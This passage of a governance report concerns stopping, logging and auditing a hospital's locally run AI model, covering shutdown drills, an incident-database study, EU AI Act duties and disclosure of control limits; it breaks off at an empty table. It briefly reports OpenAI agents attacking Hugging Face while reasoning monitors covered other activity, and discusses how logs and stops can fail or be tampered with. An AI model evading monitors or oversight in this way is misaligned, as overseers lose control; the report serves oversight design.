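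In the drill, the technical team starts 20 sessions on invented patients, and someone outside the team triggers the stop without warning. The main measurement is the time between the trigger and the last action in the appointment system's own log. The team then looks for half-finished bookings, checks that the saved logs are complete, and waits to see whether anything restarts by itself.

### Counting the actions before a halt

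An agent running 20 sessions that each act every 2 seconds takes 10 actions a second. If a stop takes 30 seconds and every session keeps acting until the end, the agent takes 300 more actions after the stop begins. If the sessions end at an even rate over the 30 seconds, it takes about 150.

In a real emergency the agent also acts while nobody has noticed the problem and while staff are deciding what to do. For *s* sessions that each act once every *τ* seconds, the number of actions after the fault begins is

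N = (s ÷ τ) × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

| What the clock includes | Total time | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| The halt alone | 30 seconds | 300 |
| 5 minutes to decide, then the halt | 5.5 minutes | 3,300 |
| An hour to notice, 5 minutes to decide, then the halt | 65.5 minutes | 39,300 |

A drill that starts with someone pressing the button measures only the first row, which in this example is less than 1 per cent of the total. Cutting the halt from 30 seconds to 10 would prevent 200 actions, while noticing the fault after half an hour instead of an hour would prevent 18,000. At the same rate, the five and a half hours between OpenAI's alert on 19 July 2026 and its first steps to stop the test would have allowed about 200,000 actions.

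The hospital could also limit each session to one action every 10 seconds, which would cut every figure in the table by four-fifths and would hardly be noticeable to patients. It could also add a delay between an instruction and its effect, as Perez recommends for actions that are hard to reverse. If reminders waited 10 minutes before going out, staff who completed the stop within 10 minutes of the first bad one could cancel them all. The delay has to suit the action, since 10 minutes makes no difference to a reminder about next month but might matter to an urgent referral.

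### What a passed drill leaves open

A passed drill is good evidence that the mechanism worked on that day, with that number of sessions and those tools. If the hospital later connects the agent to the pharmacy, the old result doesn't show whether the stop will reach the pharmacy. The team should therefore repeat the drill after every such change.

Passing 12 monthly drills in a row rules out only failure rates above about 22 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, by the same reasoning as for a run of harmless letters. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent at the same confidence would take 299 passes in a row. The hospital should therefore also inspect how the stop works and keep a second method that shares no parts with the first, such as unplugging the network cable.

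A drill also doesn't show that anyone will use the control. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a railway station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The button would presumably have passed a test that morning. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Even trained professionals hesitate. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3 per cent of cases.

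The hospital can test whether its staff would notice a fault, but only in a separate exercise. Someone could have the agent make a few obviously wrong bookings for invented patients, without warning the staff on duty, and time how long they take to suspend the agent. A good result would apply only to similar faults, and real faults may be less obvious.

Stopping the agent also leaves its earlier actions in place. Staff can restore a cancelled appointment from a backup if nobody else has taken the slot, and they can practise doing so. They cannot unsend a message or give back the day to a patient who has already travelled to the hospital for a nonexistent appointment.

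An auditor who trusts the hospital can learn a lot from a report of the drill that includes the times and the number of sessions. Without that trust, the auditor should choose the date, watch the drill in person, and compare the hospital's figures with the text-message company's records, because the hospital could run the drill with two sessions and report twenty. Even then, the auditor would see only the agent the hospital chose to stop, and a second copy could keep running elsewhere.

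### Perez's study of 1,400 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system in practice. He developed his questions on 80 of its 1,480 incidents and applied them to the other 1,400. He asked whether AI was central to the harm and what, if anything, stopped the system. If nothing did, he asked whether something could have. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read the reports and answered independently. Perez resolved their disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance, and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself.

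He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A decision by the company or another private institution | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the incidents, or 80 per cent. In 340 of those cases (35 per cent), someone had a means of stopping it but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had put one in place. Perez judged that 506 of these lacked the legal or institutional authority for a stop and 126 lacked the technology.

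The proportions were very different for agents, by which Perez means systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, including self-driving cars. Among the agents for which nobody had put a stop in place, the gap was technical in 30 cases out of 35. Of those 30, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, which is too few to say much about the hospital's appointment agent.

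The 80 per cent figure is a share of reported incidents, not the chance that a stop will fail. If someone halts a system before it does harm, the event is less likely to reach the database. It is also hard to define what counts as a stop. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after a completed harm does not count, so he recorded no stop when a shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of a collision with a child. But he did count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

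The coding was also uncertain. The two models agreed in about 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system, and in about 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez then resolved their disagreements, re-examined 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, and changed the coding of five of those 24.

The finding that authority was missing more often than technology is the most fragile of the main results. Perez classed harms from AI-generated content on online platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, but he acknowledges that another reader might call many of them technical. Reclassifying 191 of the 506 legal cases as technical would reverse the finding, and 236 of the 506 involved informational harms, which probably include many of the deepfakes. The finding that most reported harms continued without interruption does not depend on this classification.

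### What the rules on stopping require

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards, international statements and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those are aimed at systems in operation: the EU AI Act and one law each in South Korea and Vietnam. None of the forty specifies the order for shutting down an agent's parts or who may authorise its return to service. Perez left out rules written for particular activities, such as vehicle codes, so a hospital may have further duties to take faulty equipment out of use.

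Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a system the Act classes as high-risk be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must build this in, and the organisation using the system must arrange the oversight. The Act does not define a safe state, so a provider could comply with the wording and still supply a button that stops an appointment-booking system after it has cancelled one appointment but before it has booked the next. The Act also does not specify who should order a halt or on what evidence, and it gives no public authority the power to use the stop control.

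Under the Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. Perez worries that this can pass those duties to a firm less able to stop the system, because someone else still runs the model. Local deployment largely removes this problem, since a hospital that modified its system and became the provider would already have the weights, the engine and the machine.

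Bengio and colleagues include interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus. They list it separately from human oversight, which makes sense because a person watching an agent may be unable to stop it, and automatic limits can work without anyone watching. Another principle, least privilege, means giving an agent only the access its task requires. This also makes the agent easier to stop, since there is less access to revoke. Bengio and colleagues add that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects.

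### The British and American proposals

In Britain, the debate has been about whether the state should have its own stop control. In spring 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down datacentres or AI systems that threatened lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they could challenge the decision in the High Court, but could resume only after taking steps to reduce the risk and starting to monitor for incidents. Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group Control AI backed the amendment, argued that the power would help if someone used British datacentres to launch cyber attacks.

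Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an emergency power to order AI shutdowns in the House of Lords in September, arguing that the government lacks clear legal authority to do so. The government rejected the idea the same month. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), a spokesperson said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government said companies are responsible for developing their products safely, and that the bill would strengthen cyber defences in any case. It was still considering narrower measures against the most serious risks.

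The government is right that a British order could not stop a model running abroad, especially if its weights can be downloaded and run by anyone in another country. But Miotti was arguing about machines in Britain, where a minister's order could take effect immediately. The power would be useful only if officials knew which datacentre to shut down, and choosing the wrong one could do considerable harm, since hospitals and banks may depend on it. Sobel's requirement for regular exercises would have had some value even if no minister ever used the power, because operators would have found out which of their stop controls did not work.

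US Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require AI developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop their models from answering requests, cut off users, block a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after a serious incident, and the developer would have to preserve the weights and its operating records. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming operation. As of 4 October 2026, the bill was with a House subcommittee.

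The thresholds would almost certainly exclude a hospital. If the Secretary ordered the developer of an open-weight model to shut it down, the developer could stop its own servers, but the hospital's copy would keep booking appointments until someone at the hospital stopped it.

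## Logging and disclosure duties in the EU AI Act

Besides a stop button, the EU AI Act requires logging and disclosure for high-risk systems. Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26 cover what such a system must be able to log, what its supplier must disclose, who keeps the logs, and what the user must do when something looks wrong. The hospital first has to determine whether its system is high-risk.

The logging and disclosure duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a hospital that downloads open weights and builds a drafting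 tool around them can be both provider and deployer.

### Whether drafting letters is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Article 6(1) also classes AI as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by an outside body, as many medical devices must.

The hospital's letter tool probably falls outside both rules. Annex III does not mention clinical correspondence. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, and drafting a letter from a clinician's notes for that clinician to check is probably not such a purpose. Other uses of the same weights would be classified differently.

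| What the hospital uses the model for | Likely classification | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters that a clinician checks | Not high-risk | Never |
| Booking routine follow-up visits | Not high-risk | Never |
| Ranking emergency patients by urgency | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Screening job applicants | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Recommending doses | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

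The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, states that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or service efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health. A letter that gives the wrong dose could endanger health. But this test applies only to AI inside a product that the safety laws cover, such as an infusion pump, so it does not make a stand-alone letter tool high-risk.

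A system with a use listed in Annex III can avoid being classified as high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. The provider must document its reasons beforehand, and the authorities can ask to see them. EU medical device law also lets hospitals make some devices for their own use without outside assessment, so a dosing tool built in-house may not be classified as high-risk. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones.

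The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider, which here may be the hospital, writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If the documentation describes the tool as a typing aid but clinicians regularly ask it what dose to give, the request log would show the mismatch, so an inspector should read both the documentation and the log.

### When the duties begin

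The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A system already in service when the rules start to apply is exempt unless someone later makes significant changes to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

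A private hospital that began ranking emergency patients with a model in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. An inspector checking its claim in 2029 would need to know which weights, prompt and tools the hospital used at the start. The Omnibus does not define a significant change, but replacing the model would probably count as one. A hospital that wants to rely on the exemption should give a hash of the weights and configuration to an outside party before the deadline.

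### What Article 12 requires a system to log

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, which reproduces the official text, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone may have substantially modified it;
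- the provider's monitoring of the system after release;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

For a tool that ranks emergency patients, relevant events might include a nurse overriding a low-urgency rating, a failure to read a patient's record, or a change to the model's weights. Article 12 does not name any of these, nor does it mention prompts or outputs. It calls for traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the provider first decides which events are relevant. A guide from aai-institute likewise notes that the Act does not specify which data to record. It recommends unique identifiers for datasets and for each training run, which would help trace a model's origin.

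The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. EU legislators could have set a similar minimum for other systems.

Article 12 also requires only that the system be capable of logging. vLLM arguably meets this requirement under its default settings, because the deployer can turn request logging on. It is less clear whether the deployer must turn it on. Deployers have to keep the logs a system generates, but read literally, this duty does not cover logs that were never generated. A court would probably reject that reading, since a deployer with no logs would struggle to monitor the system. If the provider's instructions call for logging, leaving it off would also breach the deployer's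 duty to follow them. Providers can avoid the problem by supplying the system with logging turned on.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

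With a hosted system, the provider and the deployer may each control some of the logs. In a local deployment, the provider usually receives no logs, so it has none to which its duty applies, and the hospital holds the only copy.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. If a patient's family complained nine months after a wrong urgency rating, the hospital might lawfully have deleted the log entry, unless the system's purpose or medical records law required keeping it longer. For systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, the Omnibus allows five years to impose a fine, ten times that minimum, so the logs that might prove a breach could be gone well before the deadline. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but the order cannot recover entries already deleted. A national authority, rather than the AI Office, would normally supervise a hospital that built its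 system on another organisation's model.

### When the deployer must suspend use

The European Commission's *Article 26* summarizes the deployer's main duties as following the instructions, providing competent human oversight, monitoring the system, and reporting risks and incidents. Under Article 26(5), if a deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, the deployer must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. It must also immediately report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health.

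This gives the hospital a legal reason to use its stop control, but the duty depends on what staff recognise as a risk. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's responders investigated an alert on 27 June 2026 and let the test continue. Hospital staff could similarly notice an odd ranking and decide it was harmless. Article 26 does not expressly require a record of alarms that staff considered and dismissed, but the hospital would be wise to keep one, because without it an inspector might be unable to tell whether staff should have acted sooner.

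### What the instructions must disclose

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose and the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity established in testing. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce this performance or create risks. Where relevant, they must explain how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

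The instructions for the tool that ranks emergency patients might state that it was 94 per cent accurate for adults, that nobody has tested it on children, and that a blank rating in the log means the engine ran out of time. Explanations of log fields matter because the fields can be misleading, as the finish reason in GitLab's sample is.

The duty to disclose known or foreseeable problems does little about a hidden trigger that the provider has never discovered. Article 13 also deals mainly with the limits of the system's performance, so a provider could follow its wording closely without mentioning that the hospital's administrator can edit the log. If the hospital built the system for itself, it would be writing the instructions for its own staff.

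### How a hospital can become the provider

Suppose instead that the hospital buys a finished system and runs it on its own server. The seller is the provider at first, but Article 25 transfers that role to the hospital in any of these cases:

- The hospital puts its own name on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by using a letter-drafting tool to rank emergency patients.

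A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. If a contractor trains the weights further on the hospital's own cases, the hospital's status may depend on whether the seller planned for that training. Article 12 logs should help identify such changes, but a log that records only the model's label would not show the further training.

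The Omnibus requires the original provider to give a new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the seller's documentation could therefore leave the hospital with a provider's duties but little information about the system.

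Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. It exempts free open-source tools but not general-purpose models, which would include most large open-weight language models. The hospital could ask the model's publisher for an agreement, but the publisher may not know that the hospital has downloaded the weights.

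### What the articles leave open

The hospital could meet the wording of Article 12 with a plain text file that its administrator can edit. The article does not mention hash chains, copies held outside the hospital, or any other way of making a log tamper-evident. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. This may extend to tampering with logs, but not by the hospital's administrator, who is not an unauthorised third party.

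The articles don't specify how to prove which weights ran. Logs must help identify substantial modifications, so a careful provider would record a hash each time the engine loads a model.

Article 12 also lacks a test of whether the log records every use of the system, such as comparing two records or sending known test requests.

National authorities can demand logs and documents, inspect premises and penalise false answers. These powers give an operator good reason to be honest, but an inspector still needs a way to test the log, which the articles do not require the hospital to create. An insurer or a patient's lawyer would have to rely on other law to get the logs, because the articles give them no access.

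### The draft standards on logging

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. If the EU formally adopts a standard for this purpose, a system that meets it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers. Providers may also comply in other ways.

The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. National standards bodies voted on an earlier draft between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the standard had reached the final draft stage by 5 June. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version, which would leave providers of Annex III systems less than six months before their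 duties begin.

The European draft, prEN 18229-1, addresses the Act more directly. The version sent out for comment in May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), carries a warning that it is not yet a European Standard and may change. It has clauses on choosing events, signs of substantial modification, monitoring by deployers, storage, log protection and instructions for use, and it incorporates parts of ISO/IEC 24970. According to the German association VDE, the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as its performance or data, from changes outside it, such as new users.

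The draft goes further than Article 12 by giving log protection its own clause. But the clauses on storage, retention and protection all start on the same page, which leaves little room for detailed protections against a dishonest administrator. A provider designing a system now can use both drafts as a guide to which subjects the final standards will cover, but the requirements could still change.

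### How American brokers must keep records

Financial regulators have required trustworthy electronic records for much longer. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or themselves. Until 2023, the rule required them to store electronic records only in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. They may now instead use a system that allows changes, if it keeps an audit trail complete enough to recreate the original record. The trail must include every modification and deletion, its date and time and, if applicable, who made it.

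| Question | EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | SEC Rule 17a-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone change a record unnoticed? | No specific safeguard | Storage that prevents changes, or an audit trail |
| Did the system capture the record completely? | No specific check | Automatic verification |
| Is there a second copy? | No requirement | A backup, or equivalent redundancy |
| Can an outsider get the history of changes? | No requirement to keep such a history | The firm must be able to supply the record with its audit trail |
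| Which software produced the record? | No specific proof | No specific proof |

Suppose the hospital had to follow the SEC's rule and someone tried to change a logged dose from 50 mg to 5 mg. Under the first option the storage system would refuse the change, and under the second it would keep both values, the time of the change and the name of the person who made it.

FINRA (2022), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, says the verification requirement is meant to ensure that the system captures each record completely and accurately when someone adds it. The requirement applies under either option, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). The law firm adds that the audit trail has to cover the daily record of purchases and sales but not every update to it during the day.

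The SEC's rule would not stop every fraud, because a firm that controls the software could falsify a record before saving it, or never create one. Brokers have less opportunity to do this than the hospital, since the other party to a trade normally has its own record. The hospital's ranking of emergency patients might exist only on its own server, so the hospital arguably needs stricter safeguards than a broker.

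### Whether flexible wording is a strength

The Act covers systems as different as exam monitoring and surgical robots, and no single list of log fields would suit them all. Recording every prompt might be excessive for a small employer and harm patients' privacy in a hospital. Detailed rules also become outdated. According to SteelEye, which sells compliance software to financial firms, the SEC's rule went 25 years without an update before it allowed audit trails. EU legislators can reasonably leave details to standards, which committees can revise without a new law.

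An objection to the Act's flexible wording is that it also permits records nobody can check. Even if a provider chooses suitable events to log and the deployer keeps the logs for six months, an investigator may still be unable to tell whether the logs are genuine.

The case for flexibility is much stronger for which events to log than for how to protect the entries. A surgical robot and an exam monitor need different log fields, but an investigator of either needs to know whether someone has changed an entry. The SEC's amended rule shows that a regulator can require traceable changes without prescribing one technology. An equivalent requirement in the Act could let providers choose between write-once storage, an audit trail and hashes lodged with an outside party. This would cost small operators something, though sending an outside party one 32-byte hash an hour costs very little.

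The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, and could use them to recommend such a safeguard. The guidelines would not bind the hospital as the Act does, but they would give an inspector a standard to compare its log with.

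## Stating the limits in governance documents

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to disclose some limits of the systems' performance. But the hospital will write most of what its board, insurer and patients read about its model. Suppose its AI policy says, "All AI use is logged, monitored and can be shut down at any time." Each part could be true, because the proxy keeps a log, a filter checks doses, and an administrator can end the engine's process. A board member could still conclude that nobody can use the model without leaving a record, that someone would notice a harmful letter, and that a shutdown would undo whatever the agent had started, although the controls support none of these conclusions.

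### From a control to a claim

A control supports a claim only against a particular adversary (someone who might try to defeat it) and under certain assumptions. For example, a hash chain can reveal changes by a clerk who cannot edit the stored hashes, but it can reveal an administrator's changes only if someone outside the hospital holds a copy of the latest hash. Readers cannot judge the claim "Our log is tamper-evident" unless they know who might tamper with the log and who holds the hashes.

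Short descriptions of controls leave out details that readers then have to guess. For example, all four large providers that Ansari surveyed offer output filtering, but they do it differently. Anthropic enforces its rules on its own servers, whereas OpenAI's free moderation service checks text that a customer sends in a separate call. A hospital could truthfully write "Our provider offers output filtering" without making that call. Similarly, a provider's regional records show where it admitted and routed a request, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of where the hardware ran it.

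Accounting researchers have long studied a similar misunderstanding, called the expectation gap. Many people who rely on audited accounts expect the auditor to have searched harder for fraud than auditing standards require. The case for explicit limits depends on readers of AI policies making the same kind of mistake. The hospital could easily check this by showing twenty managers its policy sentence and asking which of several conclusions follow from it.

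Stating a limit keeps readers from drawing the wrong conclusion and shows them what evidence to get next. If the policy states that the log omits requests sent straight to the engine, an auditor knows to ask for the engine's access log. A manager who wants to connect the agent to the pharmacy knows to order another shutdown drill if the policy states that the last one covered only the appointment system.

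### Ansari's ratings of twenty mechanisms

Ansari's study shows how much a rating can change when a specific adversary is considered. It covers twenty mechanisms for governing models in use: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rated the readiness of each on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and chose the less ready rating when in doubt. The evidence included documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which Ansari searched by keyword instead of reading in full.

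A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five. The weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74. It falls to 0.53 if all disagreements count equally, regardless of size.

Fifteen mechanisms received the top rating, which means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. Reporting capability test results qualifies, for instance, although none of the providers signs its results cryptographically, so readers have to trust the company's report.

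Ansari then rated each mechanism against twelve adversaries, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, the deployer, the user, and someone who trains the model further. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari judged adequate against users and deployers.

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | State-level capability |
|---|---|---|---|
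| A user | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| The deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Against a state-level deployer, Ansari rated seventeen mechanisms inadequate and three partial. The three were hardware attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits.

Output filtering shows why the ratings have to name an adversary. A filter can work well against an ordinary user who asks for something dangerous, but someone who can retrain the model may be able to make it produce text that the filter doesn't recognise. Rating the filter simply "currently deployable" or "inadequate" would mislead readers about one of these adversaries. Ansari therefore rates it deployable against users and cooperative deployers, and inadequate against people with at least medium capability who train the model further.

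The adversary ratings are less certain than the readiness ratings, because nobody rated them a second time. Ansari rated hardware attestation adequate against a deployer of medium capability but not against one of low capability, which looks odd because the less capable deployer should be easier to stop. Ansari also rated test reporting adequate against someone who retrains a model, at every level of capability, but concedes in the discussion that a capable adversary could decline to run the test or test a different model, and marks the rating for reconsideration. A reader who copied only the ratings would miss that warning, which is a good reason to put each limit beside the claim it qualifies.

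Ansari treats local deployment as a gap in the study's coverage and doesn't rate it separately. The hospital can't safely fill this gap by using the ratings for a low-capability deployer. Ansari attributes ten of the seventeen failures against a state-level deployer to the state running models on its own machines, where a provider's meters, filters and quotas don't apply. The hospital would find it much harder than a state to forge a chip maker's keys, but it also runs its model on its own server, so no provider sees its requests.

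Ansari also notes that controls outside the model, such as a separate filter, can survive retraining unless the person who retrains the model also controls the platform. At the hospital, one administrator may control both the model and the platform. In other cases the hospital is better off than the ratings indicate. Ansari calls power monitoring for individual requests speculative because no provider offers it to customers. The hospital couldn't easily measure the power used by each letter, but it could put an ordinary meter on its server now.

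### What assurance reports already disclose

Accountants already have conventions for stating limits. ISAE 3000 (Revised) is the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial statements. It requires the report to describe, where appropriate, any significant inherent limitations in measuring or evaluating the subject. Reports on an organisation's controls typically warn that controls may not prevent or detect every error, and that a conclusion about one period may not hold in the next because the controls could stop working. The second warning applies closely to the hospital's model, because its past letters are limited evidence of what it would do in new circumstances.

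The standard also distinguishes reasonable assurance from limited assurance, for which the practitioner does less work. The practitioner has to explain this difference in a limited-assurance report, so that readers don't overestimate how thorough the check was.

A SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality, also divides responsibility between the company and its customers. The company can list controls that it assumes its customers operate, and the accountant normally states that the examination did not cover them. Suppose the text-message company that sends the hospital's reminders has such a report and assumes that the hospital closes the accounts of staff who leave. If the hospital doesn't, a former employee could message patients even though every control the accountant examined had worked.

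With a local model, the hospital has no service company to divide the work with, but it could write a similar list for its own departments. The technical team might assume that clinicians read every draft before sending it, while the clinicians assume that the filter catches wrong doses. Writing both assumptions down would show that each group is relying on the other.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which offer another way to state the limit because each level indicates how much deception the auditor tried to rule out. If an audit of the hospital assumed that its managers were honest, an investigator who saw that level named at the top of the report would know not to use the audit as evidence of the managers' honesty.

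A safety case can also state limits. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. The hospital's safety case might claim that its letter tool is acceptably safe for drafts that a clinician checks. The evidence could be a trial in which clinicians caught 48 of 50 planted dose errors, and the assumption would be that they read as carefully on a busy ward as in the trial. If the log later shows clinicians approving drafts within five seconds, the assumption is probably false, and anyone with the safety case can see which conclusion depends on it.

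All these conventions can become boilerplate that people stop reading. The paragraph on inherent limitations is often almost the same from one report to the next, since any control can fail. Longer documents can have the same problem. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. A British inquiry found in 2009 that the safety case for the Nimrod had largely been a paperwork exercise, and that the contractor had not told its customer how many hazards it had left unresolved.

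The hospital can reduce the problem by asking whether each limit could appear unchanged in another hospital's documents. "Controls may fail" could, but "The filter checks doses of one drug" probably could not. This test improves the first version of a document, but it doesn't stop someone from copying a good sentence for years while the system changes. The best defence against this is to give every limit an expiry date and a named person who has to check it before renewing it.

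### What Illinois and the White House ask auditors to disclose

Two American measures from 2026 call for outside auditors at leading AI companies. One of them, Illinois's SB 315, requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The audit covers compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they manage serious risks (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

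The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency.

An auditor could do all of this without naming the adversary they considered or listing the questions they could not answer. They could also find full compliance with a weak framework. Auditing standards might still lead them to state limits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes a requirement that audits be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American assurance standards and ISAE 3000 both call for a description of significant inherent limitations. But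 the safety of frontier models is a new subject for auditors, and they may disagree about which standards apply.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much less detailed. President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. It is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company commits to working with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The results go to a committee of the company's board. That clause doesn't require the auditor to tell the public anything or to state any limits, and the accord specifies no single testing method, according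 to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

A control can be "operating as intended" and still miss the most serious events. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning concentrated on employees' coding agents. An auditor might have found that this monitoring was operating as intended during the attack. An audit report would be more useful if it also stated which models and activities the monitoring covered.

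Ansari argues that hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs need an independent authority, which industry self-regulation alone cannot supply, but allows that independent auditors could change this. Whether the Accord's auditors do will depend partly on how independent they are of the companies that choose them.

Neither measure is aimed at hospitals, but the hospital can ask for more in its own audit contract. It could require the auditor to name the adversary, list any access the hospital refused, and describe the open questions.

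Publishing the answers might help attackers. If the hospital announced that nobody reads its alerts between midnight and six, an intruder would know when to act. The hospital should fix such a weakness before disclosing it. Publishing many of the other limits would reveal little to the people who could exploit them. The administrator already knows that log entries can be changed until their hash is sent outside the hospital, and anyone can download the model's weights and study its faults.

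The objection still applies to weaknesses that outsiders don't know about and the hospital can't fix quickly. The hospital can give the details to the auditor and publish a shorter version, much as Illinois allows developers to redact their audit reports. But an operator could also use redactions to hide something embarrassing, so the auditor should state in the public version whether the redactions removed anything important, as the outside investigators did after the Hugging Face incident.

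### A one-page statement for the hospital

The following specimen covers the hospital's letter-drafting model and its appointment agent. The results and dates are invented.

*Statement of 1 October 2026, for the board and the insurer. It considers mistakes, outside intruders and a dishonest administrator. It assumes that the hospital's management is not trying to deceive the reader.*

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Not established | Next review |
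|---|---|---|---|---|
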